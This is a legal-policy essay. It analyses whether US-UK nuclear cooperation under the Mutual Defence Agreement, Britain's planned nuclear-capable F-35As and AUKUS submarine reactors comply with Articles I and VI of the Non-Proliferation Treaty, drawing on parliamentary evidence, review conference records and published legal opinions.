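A warhead's finished plutonium pit is hard to classify in the table. It is not a complete weapon, so Article I probably would not prohibit the United States from sending one to Britain. But the Atomic Energy Commission's reference to "unfabricated" material suggests that in 1969 the United States was not sending shaped cores. If so, its practice was more restrictive than the treaty required.

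### Whether a set of parts could be an indirect transfer

Article I prohibits transferring weapons "directly, or indirectly", and Chamberlain and colleagues rely on these words to argue that the MDA breaches the article. On this argument, if the United States gives Britain a warhead's design, materials and specially made parts, it has supplied almost everything that makes up a weapon. It would be strange if the treaty prohibited only the last step.

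The grammar of Article I weighs against treating the supply of designs and parts as an indirect transfer of a weapon. "Directly, or indirectly" describes how a transfer happens, for example through a third country or an alliance, while the thing transferred must still be a weapon, a device or control over one. The structure of the article weighs against this reading more strongly. If supplying designs and parts were already an indirect transfer, the transfer clause would prohibit it for every recipient, and much of the assistance clause would be unnecessary. The drafters wrote a separate rule about assistance and limited it to non-nuclear-weapon states, which makes sense only if assistance and transfer are different things.

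But this reply has limits. States must interpret a treaty in good faith, so the transfer clause should apply if the United States sent Britain every component of a warhead, including the pit, ready for assembly, even if it shipped them separately and called them parts. Neither the treaty nor the negotiating history specifies when a collection of parts becomes a weapon. The objection is sound in principle, but whether it succeeds depends on what the United States has actually sent.

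The public evidence suggests that Britain does not receive complete kits. Chamberlain and colleagues report that Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has its own plutonium facility, A-90. Its experience there apparently helped the American laboratory at Los Alamos prepare to resume making pits. In April 2003, Los Alamos announced that it had made the first American pit in 14 years. The United States was therefore not making new pits for its own weapons for most of the 1990s, and it is unlikely to have been making them for Britain. It could still have supplied old ones, but there is no public sign that it did.

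The 955 non-nuclear parts that went to Britain in 2020–23 do not show whether the transfers break Article I, because the Ministry of Defence has not disclosed what the parts were for. Britain's general reliance on American help does not answer the question either. Lord Howell suggested to the International Agreements Committee in October 2024 that other countries might think Britain could not have a nuclear capability without parts from abroad. Pitt-Rashid replied that doing without the Americans would probably be more expensive and in some respects more complex. Even if Britain could not have built a warhead without American parts, it would still be the country that built it.

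### The words missing from Article V(B)

The NPT bars the transfer of nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", but Article V(B) of the MDA mentions only "atomic weapons". A critic could say that the MDA therefore leaves open the transfer of other nuclear explosive devices, which the NPT prohibits. Singh and Chinkin noted the difference in parentheses but did not base an argument on it.

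The gap exists but is very small. Shaker shows that "other nuclear explosive devices" meant explosives for peaceful projects, such as digging canals and building dams. Several governments took these projects seriously in the 1960s, and Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to make such explosives. Most states accepted the American argument that a device able to excavate a harbour could also destroy a city, so the treaty treats peaceful nuclear explosives and nuclear weapons alike.

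Article XI(A) of the MDA defines an atomic weapon by the device's principal purpose, and the definition includes the prototypes and test devices that would be most useful to a weapons programme. The only explosive devices it excludes are those with another principal purpose, such as civil engineering. The Treaty of Tlatelolco avoids this problem because its definition depends on whether a device has characteristics suited to war, whatever its owner intends.

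Nothing else in the MDA clearly allows either state to send the other a peaceful explosive. Article III bis lists what the United States may supply, and an assembled explosive is not on the list. Britain may send "equipment", which the agreement defines broadly, but only for military purposes. An explosive device sent for those purposes would almost certainly count as a weapon or a test device. In any case, the NPT prohibits such a transfer whether or not the MDA does.

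The Ministry of Defence's 2024 memorandum to Parliament includes the words missing from Article V(B). The two governments rewrote many of the agreement's definitions that year and could easily have added those words to the article, but they did not.

### The preamble and the promise of no loopholes

According to its preamble, the NPT aims to prevent the "wider dissemination of nuclear weapons". Chamberlain and colleagues argue that the MDA does the opposite, because it is an open-ended arrangement for two states to spread information, technology and materials between themselves to develop more sophisticated weapons.

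A preamble is part of a treaty's context but does not usually impose duties of its own. Singh and Chinkin gave this one more weight than usual because Article VIII requires Review Conferences to check that the preamble's purposes are being realised. Even so, the phrase "wider dissemination of nuclear weapons" does not fit the MDA well. It refers to weapons, not information or materials, and "wider" most naturally means to more countries. Britain had possessed nuclear weapons for sixteen years when the treaty opened for signature. American help may make its arsenal better or cheaper, but it does not increase the number of nuclear-armed states.

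India made a stronger argument during the negotiations. In 1965 the General Assembly laid down principles for the treaty, including that it should have no loopholes that would let "nuclear or non-nuclear Powers" proliferate nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly. India argued that because the principle covered nuclear powers, proliferation had to include building up and improving their own arsenals, and a treaty that let them continue would not satisfy it. On this view, American help with British warheads is proliferation even though Britain already has the bomb.

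Shaker accepts that the resolution can be read this way. The American and Soviet negotiators did not really dispute the idea of vertical proliferation either, but they replied that measures against it would take longer to negotiate and should not delay a treaty to stop the spread of weapons to more countries. Their view prevailed, and the NPT lets each nuclear-weapon state keep making and improving its own weapons. Since the drafters refused to ban that, it is hard to infer from the same principle an unwritten ban on helping another nuclear-weapon state do it. The rest of India's complaint belongs under Article VI, which deals with the arms race.

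### What Hoon and Tebbit said in 2004

Critics can also point to a British minister's remark that seems to concede their case. In March 2004 Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, and Sir Kevin Tebbit, the ministry's most senior civil servant, gave evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee about a possible replacement for Trident. Hoon said he knew the options but would not describe them. Mike Gapes, a Labour member, then asked whether there might be an international or European option instead of a national one.

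Hoon saw no need to discuss anything but a national option. Tebbit added that there were obligations that "would preclude technology transfer of that kind anyway". Gapes asked whether these obligations came from the agreement with the United States, and Hoon and Tebbit both replied that they came from the non-proliferation treaty. The chairman remarked on their "extreme discomfort".

Chamberlain and colleagues read this as acknowledging that the NPT precludes technology transfer, which the MDA promotes. But Tebbit was answering a question about a European option, and he referred to transfer "of that kind". If the option involved Germany or Italy, he was right, because both are non-nuclear-weapon states and the assistance clause would prohibit Britain from helping them acquire nuclear weapons. The United States likewise said in its 1967 answers that the treaty would bar transferring weapons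 to a multilateral body.

If he was thinking of a joint project with France, his answer was wrong on the government's own reading of the treaty. On that reading, because France is also a nuclear-weapon state, the treaty would prohibit only the transfer of complete weapons or control over them. The more obvious obstacle would have been the one Gapes suggested, that the MDA prevents Britain from passing American information to a third country without American consent.

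Neither man was asked about American transfers to Britain, or discussed them. Even if they had, a hurried oral answer would be poor evidence of what nearly two hundred states had agreed. The exchange is embarrassing for the ministry mainly because its two most senior witnesses invoked the NPT without explaining which transfers it prohibits.

### The objections of 1995 and the question of silence

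Other governments have also raised the issue, most prominently at the 1995 conference that extended the NPT indefinitely. According to Chamberlain and colleagues, several countries led by Mexico used Main Committee I, which was reviewing Article I, to question whether the MDA complied with that article. Hood quotes a milder statement by Mexico, which asked to clarify some matters relating to Articles I and II, in particular the question of transfer.

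The committee's draft report went further. It noted differences of interpretation that needed clarification, "especially regarding the obligations of nuclear-weapon States parties among themselves", and said these might have led to transfers of nuclear weapons that violated the "spirit and objective" of Article I. Chamberlain and colleagues omit some words between these two points when quoting the sentence, so the suspected violations may have involved NATO's arrangements as well as, or instead of, the MDA. The draft did not allege a breach of the article's terms.

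The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, proposed that the conference reiterate that the ban on transferring weapons and explosive devices "includes transfers between nuclear weapon States". The US and UK could have accepted this wording without changing anything, because Article I already bars transfers to any recipient and the MDA already excludes complete weapons. The text would have challenged the MDA only if it had mentioned parts, materials or designs.

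The conference adopted neither text. It extended the treaty but could not agree on a final document reviewing how the treaty was working, so the committee's whole report lapsed without the states specifically rejecting the criticism. Singh and Chinkin thought this failure to agree was consistent with other states having acquiesced in the American interpretation. It is equally consistent with continuing disagreement, so it seems to prove little.

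Whether other states have tacitly accepted the transfers depends partly on how much they have objected. The best evidence for acceptance is from 1975, when the first Review Conference declared by consensus that all parties had "faithfully observed" their obligations under Articles I and II. At the time, the MDA was a published treaty under which Britain and the United States were still exchanging plutonium, tritium and enriched uranium. Four years later the UN Secretariat recorded no complaints of a breach of either article. However, Yugoslavia protested that the 1975 document did not reflect the real disagreements at the conference, and said it would have voted against the document if there had been a vote.

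The consensus weakened after that. In 1980 Morocco said it was hard not to regard the transfer of nuclear technology and equipment as contrary to Article I. In 1985 Sri Lanka asked that the final document state that the article precluded transfers between nuclear-weapon states. The conference did not include this statement, but it only "acknowledged" the nuclear-weapon states' declarations that they had complied, which is weaker than the 1975 finding. In 2005 Libya wanted the conference to call on nuclear-weapon states not to share nuclear technology or know-how except for peaceful purposes.

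A Non-Aligned Movement working paper, reported by the Acronym Institute, also asked nuclear-weapon states to refrain "among themselves" from nuclear sharing for military purposes. Taken literally, this covers the MDA, but the institute added that the request was widely understood as aimed at Israel, NATO and similar alliances. Most later protests are also about NATO, specifically the American bombs stationed in Europe.

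It is also uncertain how much other governments knew. When the British American Security Information Council brought copies of the MDA to a preparatory meeting in 2004, delegates took so many that the group's representative had to photocopy more. The text had been public for decades, but many of the diplomats responsible for the NPT apparently did not have a copy. That weakens any argument from silence, since a government that had never looked at the agreement would have had little reason to react to it.

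The record since 1975 does not meet the test Hood describes for later practice, which must be "concordant, common and consistent". There have been too many objections to say that all parties have agreed to the transfers, but the objections are too few, and most are too vague, to show that the parties have agreed to prohibit them. The 1968 wording therefore still stands, and it favours the two governments. They can rely on it without proving that anyone acquiesced. Their critics would need a later agreement extending Article I to parts, materials and designs, and no Review Conference has adopted one.

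## American bombs for British aircraft and submarine reactors for Australia

American warhead parts may lawfully go to Britain because they are not weapons and Britain is a nuclear-weapon state. Two recent projects each meet only one of these conditions. Britain plans to buy aircraft that would carry American nuclear bombs. These are complete weapons, which Article I forbids the United States to transfer to anyone. Under AUKUS, a partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, nuclear-powered submarines will go to Australia, a non-nuclear-weapon state.

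### The plan to buy F-35As

On 24 June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons, and join NATO's Dual Capable Aircraft mission. Air forces in that mission train to drop American B61 bombs. According to Hood, the United States keeps bombs under its own custody in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and could authorise those countries' crews to use them in a war. Britain has carried nuclear weapons only on submarines since the Royal Air Force (RAF) retired its own nuclear bomb, the WE177, in 1998.

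The policy has not changed since the announcement. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, provides money to buy F-35As and join the NATO mission. But the timetable has slipped. John Healey, then defence secretary, had expected the next 27 F-35s, including all 12 nuclear-capable ones, by the end of the decade, according to Shephard's *UK to receive 27 additional F-35 aircraft by end of decade*. The first F-35A is now due in the early 2030s, according to an RAF briefing in July reported in Jennings's *Farnborough 2026* (2026). That month the RAF was still working out how many aircraft and how much refuelling the mission would need, according to Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* (2026). Any breach of Article I through a British F-35A is therefore several years away.

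### What is known about Lakenheath

Reports that American bombs have already returned to Britain mainly concern RAF Lakenheath in Suffolk, home of the US Air Force's 48th Fighter Wing, whose jets can carry the B61-12, the newest version of the B61 bomb. The British F-35As will be based elsewhere, at RAF Marham. The Arms Control Association's *UK Seeks to Boost Nuclear Capability* cites the analyst Hans Kristensen's figure of about 110 American B61s at Lakenheath in the early 2000s. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2008 that they had been removed.

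Official documents show that the base is being prepared to store nuclear weapons again. American budget requests have listed upgrades since 2022, and in January 2026 a British defence agency applied for planning permission for a fence and other security works. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026), published on 5 November, compared these plans with new satellite images. A security perimeter that had enclosed ten aircraft shelters is being extended to enclose 22, each with an underground vault for bombs.

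The evidence that the vaults already contain bombs is circumstantial. In July 2025 an American C-17 transport stopped in the area of Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, where the US Air Force loads nuclear weapons, and then flew to Lakenheath. *How the US Air Force brought nuclear weapons to Lakenheath air base*, by the British campaigners Nukewatch, describes a fire tender beside the aircraft, a halt to other flights, and loading trucks of a type certified for nuclear weapons. Alberque's *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath* concludes from the flight data that B61-12s have arrived and that the RAF's F-35As will probably use them too. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) states as fact that the bombs are there.

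Neither government has confirmed that American nuclear weapons were delivered to RAF Lakenheath in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* noted that, according to American budget documents, the base still needed better security and command systems before taking on a nuclear mission. In November 2026 the federation still considered the question open. A delivery in 2025 is plausible, but the unfinished perimeter is a real reason for doubt.

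The answer matters less for Article I than the publicity suggests. If American personnel guard the bombs and American crews would drop them, the United States has moved its weapons to Britain without giving Britain possession or control of them. The legal question is harder when a British crew is to carry one of the bombs.

### When control of a bomb passes

On the American reading, buying the aircraft does not itself breach Article I, because an aircraft is a means of delivery. But the transfer clause applies equally to an American bomb for a British crew and one for a Belgian crew. The MDA provides no exception, since it also excludes complete weapons.

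The United States answers that no transfer takes place in peacetime, because it keeps custody of the bombs. In the paper it gave the Soviet Union in April 1967, it said that stationing weapons on allied territory handed over neither the weapons nor control of them before a decision to go to war. After such a decision, it said, the treaty "would no longer be controlling". It also said that the treaty did not deal with allied consultation and planning, so long as no transfer resulted.

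Hood tested these claims against the Vienna Convention's rules and found that the NPT's text does not settle the peacetime ones. Flying a bomb to a foreign base is a "transfer" if the word means moving something from one place to another, but not if it means handing over possession or control. Training is harder to classify because the answer may depend on how much access a foreign crew has to the weapon during an exercise. "Control" is also ambiguous, since a state that helps plan nuclear strikes has some influence over the weapons but not the final say.

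Defenders of the NATO arrangements are only partly right that the states negotiating the treaty knew about them. The Soviet government had the American paper, and the Americans warned it that officially opposing their interpretation would cause a very serious problem. The United States had also worked out the interpretation with its allies, and Shaker writes that it told "key delegations" in the negotiating committee. But Hood found no discussion of the interpretation in the committee's records, and American files show that the government deliberately waited to publish it until the treaty had opened for signature.

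Other states understood the text differently. Czechoslovakia welcomed it in August 1967 as leaving no loopholes for the spread of nuclear weapons, and a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing the American position. India complained that the draft did not deal with stationing weapons abroad or training other countries' forces to use them, and Mauritius made a similar complaint about storage in 1968. These two objections support the American position on peacetime deployment, because both critics thought the text allowed it. They do not show that anyone outside NATO and the Soviet government knew of the claim that the treaty would lapse in war, which Britain would have to rely on for its crews to drop American bombs.

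Hood reached a firm conclusion on only one of the four practices examined, finding that the treaty forbids wartime transfer. No provision of the NPT ends it when war begins. Article X allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, but the party must give three months' notice. That procedure would make little sense if the treaty lapsed automatically in the most extreme emergency. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 draft articles on the effects of war, armed conflict likewise does not automatically end or suspend a treaty.

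Some of Hood's other evidence is weaker. The 1985 Review Conference agreed on the aim of preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances", which Hood takes as confirmation that Articles I and II apply in wartime. But those words describe the aim, and the NATO governments that joined the consensus did not give up their arrangements. The drafting history also adds little, because the negotiating committee never discussed wartime transfers. The argument from the treaty's text is strong enough without this evidence.

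Hood was writing about transfers to non-nuclear-weapon states, but the conclusion also applies to Britain because the transfer clause does not distinguish between recipients. Under the definition that Shaker adopted, a state that hands over custody gives up control, even if it keeps the final decision to fire. A British pilot who took off with a B61-12 would have custody of it, whatever the American president had authorised. The United States would then be in breach of Article I, unless it had already left the treaty. Britain, unlike Belgium, has no matching duty under Article II.

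The official British announcement, as reproduced by Defence Industry Europe, says the aircraft will be available for NATO's nuclear mission "in a crisis". This creates a further difficulty, because a crisis is not necessarily a war, and even under the American theory the treaty would still apply until a decision to go to war. The phrase may just be loose drafting, but it would matter if the United States planned to release bombs to British crews before that decision.

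It is less clear that preparing for a wartime transfer breaks Article I today. The transfer clause prohibits a transfer but contains no wording about buying aircraft or training crews for one. Critics could reply that a state does not perform a treaty in good faith while planning to do what it forbids. This argument is reasonable, but much less direct than one based on the actual transfer of a bomb.

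The ambiguity has also been useful to Russia. In 2015 Russia called NATO's nuclear sharing a blatant violation of Articles I and II. In 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and defended the decision by saying that the United States had done the same with its allies for decades.

### Why the legal opinions turn to Article VI

CND asked Christine Chinkin and Louise Arimatsu whether the purchase would breach the NPT, including Article VI. In their opinion of September 2025, they found a breach of Article VI and made no argument under Article I. The 2004 advice on the MDA, which Chinkin co-wrote, also relied on Article VI.

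After the Cold War, Britain dismantled its air-delivered bombs and presented this to other NPT members as progress on disarmament. As late as March 2025, it pointed out in a draft report to them that it was the only nuclear-weapon state with a single delivery system. Three months later, the government announced that it would restore the RAF's nuclear role. At the 2000 Review Conference, the parties had agreed that disarmament measures should be irreversible and that nuclear weapons should have a diminishing role in security policies. Chinkin and Arimatsu's opinion concludes that the announcement was inconsistent with both commitments and itself put Britain in breach of Article VI.

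In reply to a parliamentary question, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that the aircraft would serve NATO's mission and would not expand Britain's national deterrent, Martin Chomsky reported in *UK confirms planned F-35A jets will serve NATO dual-capable role*. That is accurate insofar as the bombs would belong to the United States and Britain could not use them alone. But the original announcement called the purchase "the biggest strengthening of the UK's nuclear posture in a generation", which is hard to reconcile with a promise to give nuclear weapons a smaller role. Britain also counted the end of the RAF's nuclear role as disarmament, so it cannot easily treat the return of that role as irrelevant.

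The opinion is less persuasive in claiming that any unilateral step to improve a state's nuclear capabilities, in number or quality, is inconsistent with Article VI. That rule would rule out nearly every modernisation programme the five nuclear-weapon states have carried out since 1970. The case against the F-35A can rest on the narrower argument that Britain reversed a measure it had reported as disarmament.

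A court is unlikely to decide the point. In 2017, after the Marshall Islands case, Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It now excludes disputes about nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons unless all the other nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have also consented and are parties to the case. Chinkin and Arimatsu regard this as a further failure of good faith.

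Hood also recommends Article VI, but had expected to reach a different conclusion. Hood had always read Articles I and II as prohibiting nuclear sharing, but found their wording and history too ambiguous to support that view. On Hood's reading, Article VI allowed NATO countries to keep their arrangements when they joined the treaty but required continuing progress towards disarmament, which by now should have included giving up nuclear sharing. Hood considers the Belarus deployment a plainer violation because it introduced a new arrangement, a move away from disarmament. Britain's decision to join the NATO mission is open to the same objection, although Britain, unlike Belarus, already has its own nuclear weapons.

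### Why submarine reactors escape the assistance clause

AUKUS raises the opposite problem, since Australia has none of Britain's privileges under the NPT. Commodore Paul Carter, an official on the submarine programme, known as pillar 1, told the International Agreements Committee in October 2024 that the United States would first sell Australia three complete Virginia-class submarines. Britain and Australia would then each build submarines of a new class, SSN-AUKUS, to a British design that includes American technology. Rolls-Royce would make the reactors, and Australia planned to build its submarines in Adelaide. Britain's investment plan of June 2026 also covers its commitment to AUKUS (Davey, 2026, *UK releases Defence Investment Plan*).

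The submarines will be nuclear-powered but carry conventional weapons. The assistance clause covers only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, and a propulsion reactor is neither, because it releases its energy gradually to drive a ship. The reactor has a military purpose, but the clause does not mention military uses of nuclear energy in general. Helping Australia to acquire one is therefore lawful.

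Lord Coaker, a defence minister, relied on the same distinction in a Lords debate in October 2024 (Hansard, *UK-US Co-operation on Using Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence*, 2024). He called the AUKUS propulsion agreement "fully compatible" with Britain's NPT obligations. He said it does not permit Britain or the United States to supply nuclear weapons to Australia, and that Australia had reaffirmed that it would not seek them. This answer is sound for the reactor itself, but the fuel is a more difficult issue because American and British naval reactors use highly enriched uranium, which could also be used in a bomb.

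### The unresolved question of safeguards

Article III of the NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of inspection and accounting, on all nuclear material in peaceful activities. The standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from ordinary safeguards while using it for a military purpose that the treaty does not prohibit, such as submarine propulsion, but the state must first make an arrangement with the agency. No state had completed such an arrangement when the AUKUS partners announced their plan in 2021.

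The talks were still under way when British officials gave evidence in October 2024. Joe Pitt-Rashid told the International Agreements Committee that Australia would need a bilateral agreement with the agency, and that Britain and the United States were helping it get one. Lord Hannay asked whether the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had to give an opinion on the project. The officials said only that Grossi was engaged on the subject. They expected the talks to confirm that AUKUS was consistent with the NPT, so the governments were asserting its compatibility before the inspection arrangements were complete.

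The partners' main technical reassurance is that Australia will receive each reactor as a fully built power module. According to Carter, Australia would have no access to the fuel inside and should have no need for it. Removing uranium from a sealed reactor would be slow, dangerous and hard to hide, which makes it an unattractive way to get material for a bomb.

But a sealed module is difficult to inspect. The agency must verify that the fuel is still there without learning secret details of the reactor's design, and a submarine can be at sea for months. The problem continues after the submarine retires, because Australia will be responsible for disposing of the reactor safely. Carter said the partners were still working with the agency on how to apply safeguards to the modules.

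The greater risk is probably the precedent. Few governments suspect Australia of wanting nuclear weapons, but other non-nuclear-weapon states have the same clause in their safeguards agreements. One of them could enrich its own uranium, say that it was for submarines and ask to remove it from ordinary inspection. Unlike Australia, it would not have a sealed foreign reactor to offer as reassurance. If the agency accepts weak terms for Australia out of trust, it will find it harder to insist on strict terms for a country it trusts less.

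### Why AUKUS needs the MDA

Carter described the MDA and the AUKUS propulsion agreement as "completely separate". The AUKUS agreement has three parties and, unlike the MDA, covers propulsion alone. Yet he told the committee that without the MDA and its latest amendment "we could not be doing AUKUS pillar 1".

He said this was because the project needs American technology. The new submarine is a British design, but its builders are adding American systems to it, and Britain receives American naval reactor technology under the MDA. Because the MDA also limits what Britain may pass to third countries, Britain generally needs American consent to share that technology with Australia. The propulsion agreement extended an earlier three-way agreement, which had covered only information, to transfers of equipment.

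This makes the line between propulsion and weapons much more important with Australia than between Britain and the United States. Those two governments may share both kinds of information with each other, but neither may help Australia to make a weapon. Pitt-Rashid told the committee that the two subjects were completely separate and that different parts of the defence nuclear organisation dealt with them. Lord Howell replied that this needed to be made very clear, because it caused confusion "even in this House", and Pitt-Rashid agreed that it did. The three governments are largely responsible for keeping the two subjects separate, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards track nuclear material and cannot show what engineers have told one another.

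## Whether the transfers break Article VI

Article VI gives the MDA's critics a better argument than Article I does, but renewing the agreement probably did not breach Article VI. The article obliges states to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, but it does not forbid a nuclear-weapon state from keeping its weapons, or accepting help with them, in the meantime. A more serious complaint is that Britain has done little negotiating, and the MDA is only supporting evidence for that.

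### The argument Singh and Chinkin made in 2004

The main legal case against the MDA is Singh and Chinkin's advice of July 2004, which the Acronym Institute published. They began with the negotiation of the 1968 treaty, in which India, Brazil, Canada, the Scandinavian states and others pressed the United States and the Soviet Union to include a commitment on disarmament. The draft of August 1967 mentioned an end to the arms race only in its preamble, and Sweden in particular insisted on strengthening Article VI once it appeared. Singh and Chinkin concluded that this commitment was part of what the non-nuclear states received for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, and so was one of the treaty's central duties.

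They next cited the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is lawful. The judges unanimously found an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. On this reading, a state cannot satisfy Article VI by negotiating indefinitely.

At the 2000 Review Conference, the parties went further and adopted by consensus a list of practical steps for carrying out Article VI. In it, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely. Singh and Chinkin treated this undertaking as a later agreement on the treaty's meaning, and so as an authoritative guide to what Article VI now requires.

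Finally, the lawyers compared these duties with the MDA's stated purposes. Article III bis permits transfers that improve Britain's "operational readiness" and its ability to design, develop and make atomic weapons. President George W. Bush, recommending the 2004 renewal to Congress, wrote that Britain intended to keep viable nuclear forces and that helping it do so was in America's interest. The lawyers inferred "continuation and indeed enhancement of the nuclear programme, not progress towards its discontinuation", and so thought it "strongly arguable" that renewal would breach the NPT. This reasoning does not depend on their separate argument about which treaty came later.

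### What "strongly arguable" means

An English barrister who calls a case "arguable" means that it is serious enough to put to a court, and "strongly arguable" means that the barrister also thinks it is a good case. A barrister who uses the phrase is not predicting that the case would win or stating that Britain is in breach.

Campaigners often dropped the lawyers' qualification. Johnson (2004), in *Renewal of US-UK Nuclear Cooperation 'in Breach of NPT' say Eminent Lawyers*, quoted their phrase accurately but also wrote that the MDA "directly contravenes" the treaty's essential object and purposes, which the lawyers had not said. The lawyers' clients had asked them only about Britain, but Article VI binds the United States equally, so if renewing the agreement breaches the article, both governments are responsible.

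Singh and Chinkin took a firmer position the following year. In *The Maintenance and Possible Replacement of the Trident Nuclear Missile System* (2005), they advised the campaign group Peacerights that enhancing nuclear weapons systems violates Article VI. They listed the 2004 renewal of the MDA among the signs that Britain meant to keep its weapons. This second opinion concerned Trident, but it explains better than the first how work on weapons could breach a duty to negotiate.

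### How a duty to negotiate could limit work on weapons

Article VI does not mention possessing, maintaining or modernising nuclear weapons. Articles I and II consist almost entirely of prohibitions, so the drafters could have written one into Article VI if they had wanted to. In 1968 Brazil and India objected that the draft contained no tangible commitment to disarm, which suggests they did not think it prohibited states from improving their arsenals. Singh and Chinkin accepted in 2005 that the obligation is "not to disarm as such".

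They argued that a state that has promised to negotiate in good faith must take "no action that would make a successful outcome impossible or unlikely". They thought that extending or replacing Trident would rule out disarmament.

The principle is sound, but it does not clearly apply to the MDA. States have often negotiated cuts to weapons they were also improving. The United States and the Soviet Union modernised their missiles throughout the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Britain could likewise agree to give up a warhead it had designed with American help. Critics can reply that this help makes the weapons cheaper to keep and so weakens Britain's incentive to negotiate them away. That is plausible, but an efficient British warhead factory would have the same effect, and few people would call that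 a breach of Article VI.

Hood argues that Article VI has come to prohibit NATO's nuclear sharing. A critic could similarly argue that the NPT's drafters tolerated the MDA as an existing arrangement that should have been winding down by now. But this reasoning applies to everything the five nuclear-weapon states do to sustain their arsenals, so it gives no special reason to condemn help from an ally.

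India's old complaint about the improvement of existing arsenals is also stronger here than under Article I, because Article VI refers to ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". By any ordinary meaning, that date passed long ago. But the duty is still to negotiate an end to the race, and it binds rivals as well as allies.

### The weight of the 1996 opinion

An advisory opinion does not bind any state. The General Assembly had asked the Court about threatening or using nuclear weapons, not about negotiating. The American lawyer Richard Falk, whom Singh and Chinkin quote, observed that the judges did not need the finding on negotiations to answer the question and had made a deliberate effort to include it.

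Even so, Britain could not easily dismiss the finding. The judges based it on Article VI itself and were unanimous, although they split evenly on whether using nuclear weapons could be lawful in extreme self-defence. The bench included judges from all five nuclear-weapon states.

British statements tend to keep to the treaty's wording and leave out the duty to conclude negotiations, which the Court added. In its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), prepared for other NPT members, the UK government accepts an obligation "to pursue negotiations in good faith" but does not mention concluding them.

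It is uncertain what the addition requires, because no state can conclude a treaty alone. The Court described a duty to achieve a "precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, but Britain could negotiate perfectly and still fail because Russia or China refused to sign. The most workable reading is that each state must genuinely try to reach an agreement and must not obstruct one. This is a demanding standard for diplomacy, but it gives very little guidance on whether two allies may exchange warhead designs while the diplomacy continues.

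### The weight of the 2000 undertakings

The documents of a Review Conference do not amend the NPT, as the 2004 advice acknowledged. But Britain has continued to endorse them, so it cannot easily treat the commitments in them as irrelevant to the Article VI duty they were meant to carry out. Its ambassador, John Freeman, told the 2005 conference that Britain was still implementing the decisions of 1995 and 2000. The UK government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (February 2026) reaffirmed the commitments of 2000 and 2010.

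The content of the undertakings is a greater problem for the critics. The promise to eliminate arsenals has no date, and the list of steps does not mention cooperation between nuclear-weapon states. One step says that disarmament should make the world more stable and should follow "the principle of undiminished security for all". The 2004 advice left out the words about undiminished security when it quoted the passage. Britain still uses that principle to explain why it is disarming slowly. But the same step also calls for further unilateral reductions by the nuclear-weapon states, so it does not allow each of them to wait for the others.

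Britain also argues that now is the wrong time for disarmament. In a ministerial statement of February 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), it promises to support progress "where conditions allow". According to an analysis by Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, the treaty does not contain that condition. The preamble expresses a desire to ease international tension in order to "facilitate" disarmament. Less tension would make disarmament easier, but the drafters did not make it a prerequisite. This seems right, because a government must still seek talks even if hostility between governments may explain why they fail.

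The British draft report of 2025 says that the security environment does not allow Britain "to disarm unilaterally now". This answers a demand many campaigners make, but Article VI does not require unilateral disarmament. The statement does not address what Britain has done to bring about negotiations.

### Safety work and the replacement warhead

Some of the cooperation under the MDA adds no weapons and would be useful even to a state that was reducing its arsenal. Old warheads need inspection and repair until they are dismantled, and scientists who understand their materials can do this work more safely.

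The 2004 advice contains some evidence for this defence, though the lawyers cited it for the opposite purpose. In 2002 the Atomic Weapons Establishment wrote that exchanges under the MDA had helped Britain bring warheads into service with far fewer nuclear tests than any other nuclear-weapon state. This shows that the MDA matters to the weapons programme. It also suggests that American data made it easier for Britain to stop testing after 1991 and to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1998. Bringing that treaty into force was one of the steps the NPT parties agreed in 2000.

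Besides safety and maintenance, the MDA allows the United States and Britain to share information expressly to improve each other's weapon designs. Britain's 2010 Teutates Treaty with France is narrower. According to the British draft report, it supports cooperation on the safety and security of nuclear weapons, on certifying that stockpiled warheads still work, and on countering nuclear terrorism.

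Britain is developing a new warhead, Astraea, which is due to start replacing the existing one in the late 2030s. The Federation of American Scientists reports that its design and production will have a "very close connection" to a future American warhead, the W93. Britain had spent £127 million on the programme by March 2022. The arsenal will not grow if each new warhead replaces an old one, but a government does not start such a programme unless it expects to have nuclear weapons for decades. The programme is therefore fair evidence of Britain's intentions, and it is difficult to describe as stewardship. It would be evidence of bad faith only if Britain also refused to discuss giving up its weapons in an agreement with the other nuclear powers.

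### Britain's record since the Cold War

Britain's arsenal shrank for about twenty years after the Cold War. Britain retired its air-delivered bombs, and the 1998 defence review cut operationally available warheads to fewer than 200. In 2010 the government promised to cut the whole stockpile to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. Britain has also observed a moratorium since 1995 on producing fissile material for weapons, although the moratorium is less restrictive because the MDA allows the United States to supply such material.

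Whatever its stated purposes, the MDA did not prevent Britain from cutting its arsenal. It was in force throughout these reductions, and the two governments renewed it in 1994 and 2004 while the cuts were under way. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that renewal is incompatible with disarmament.

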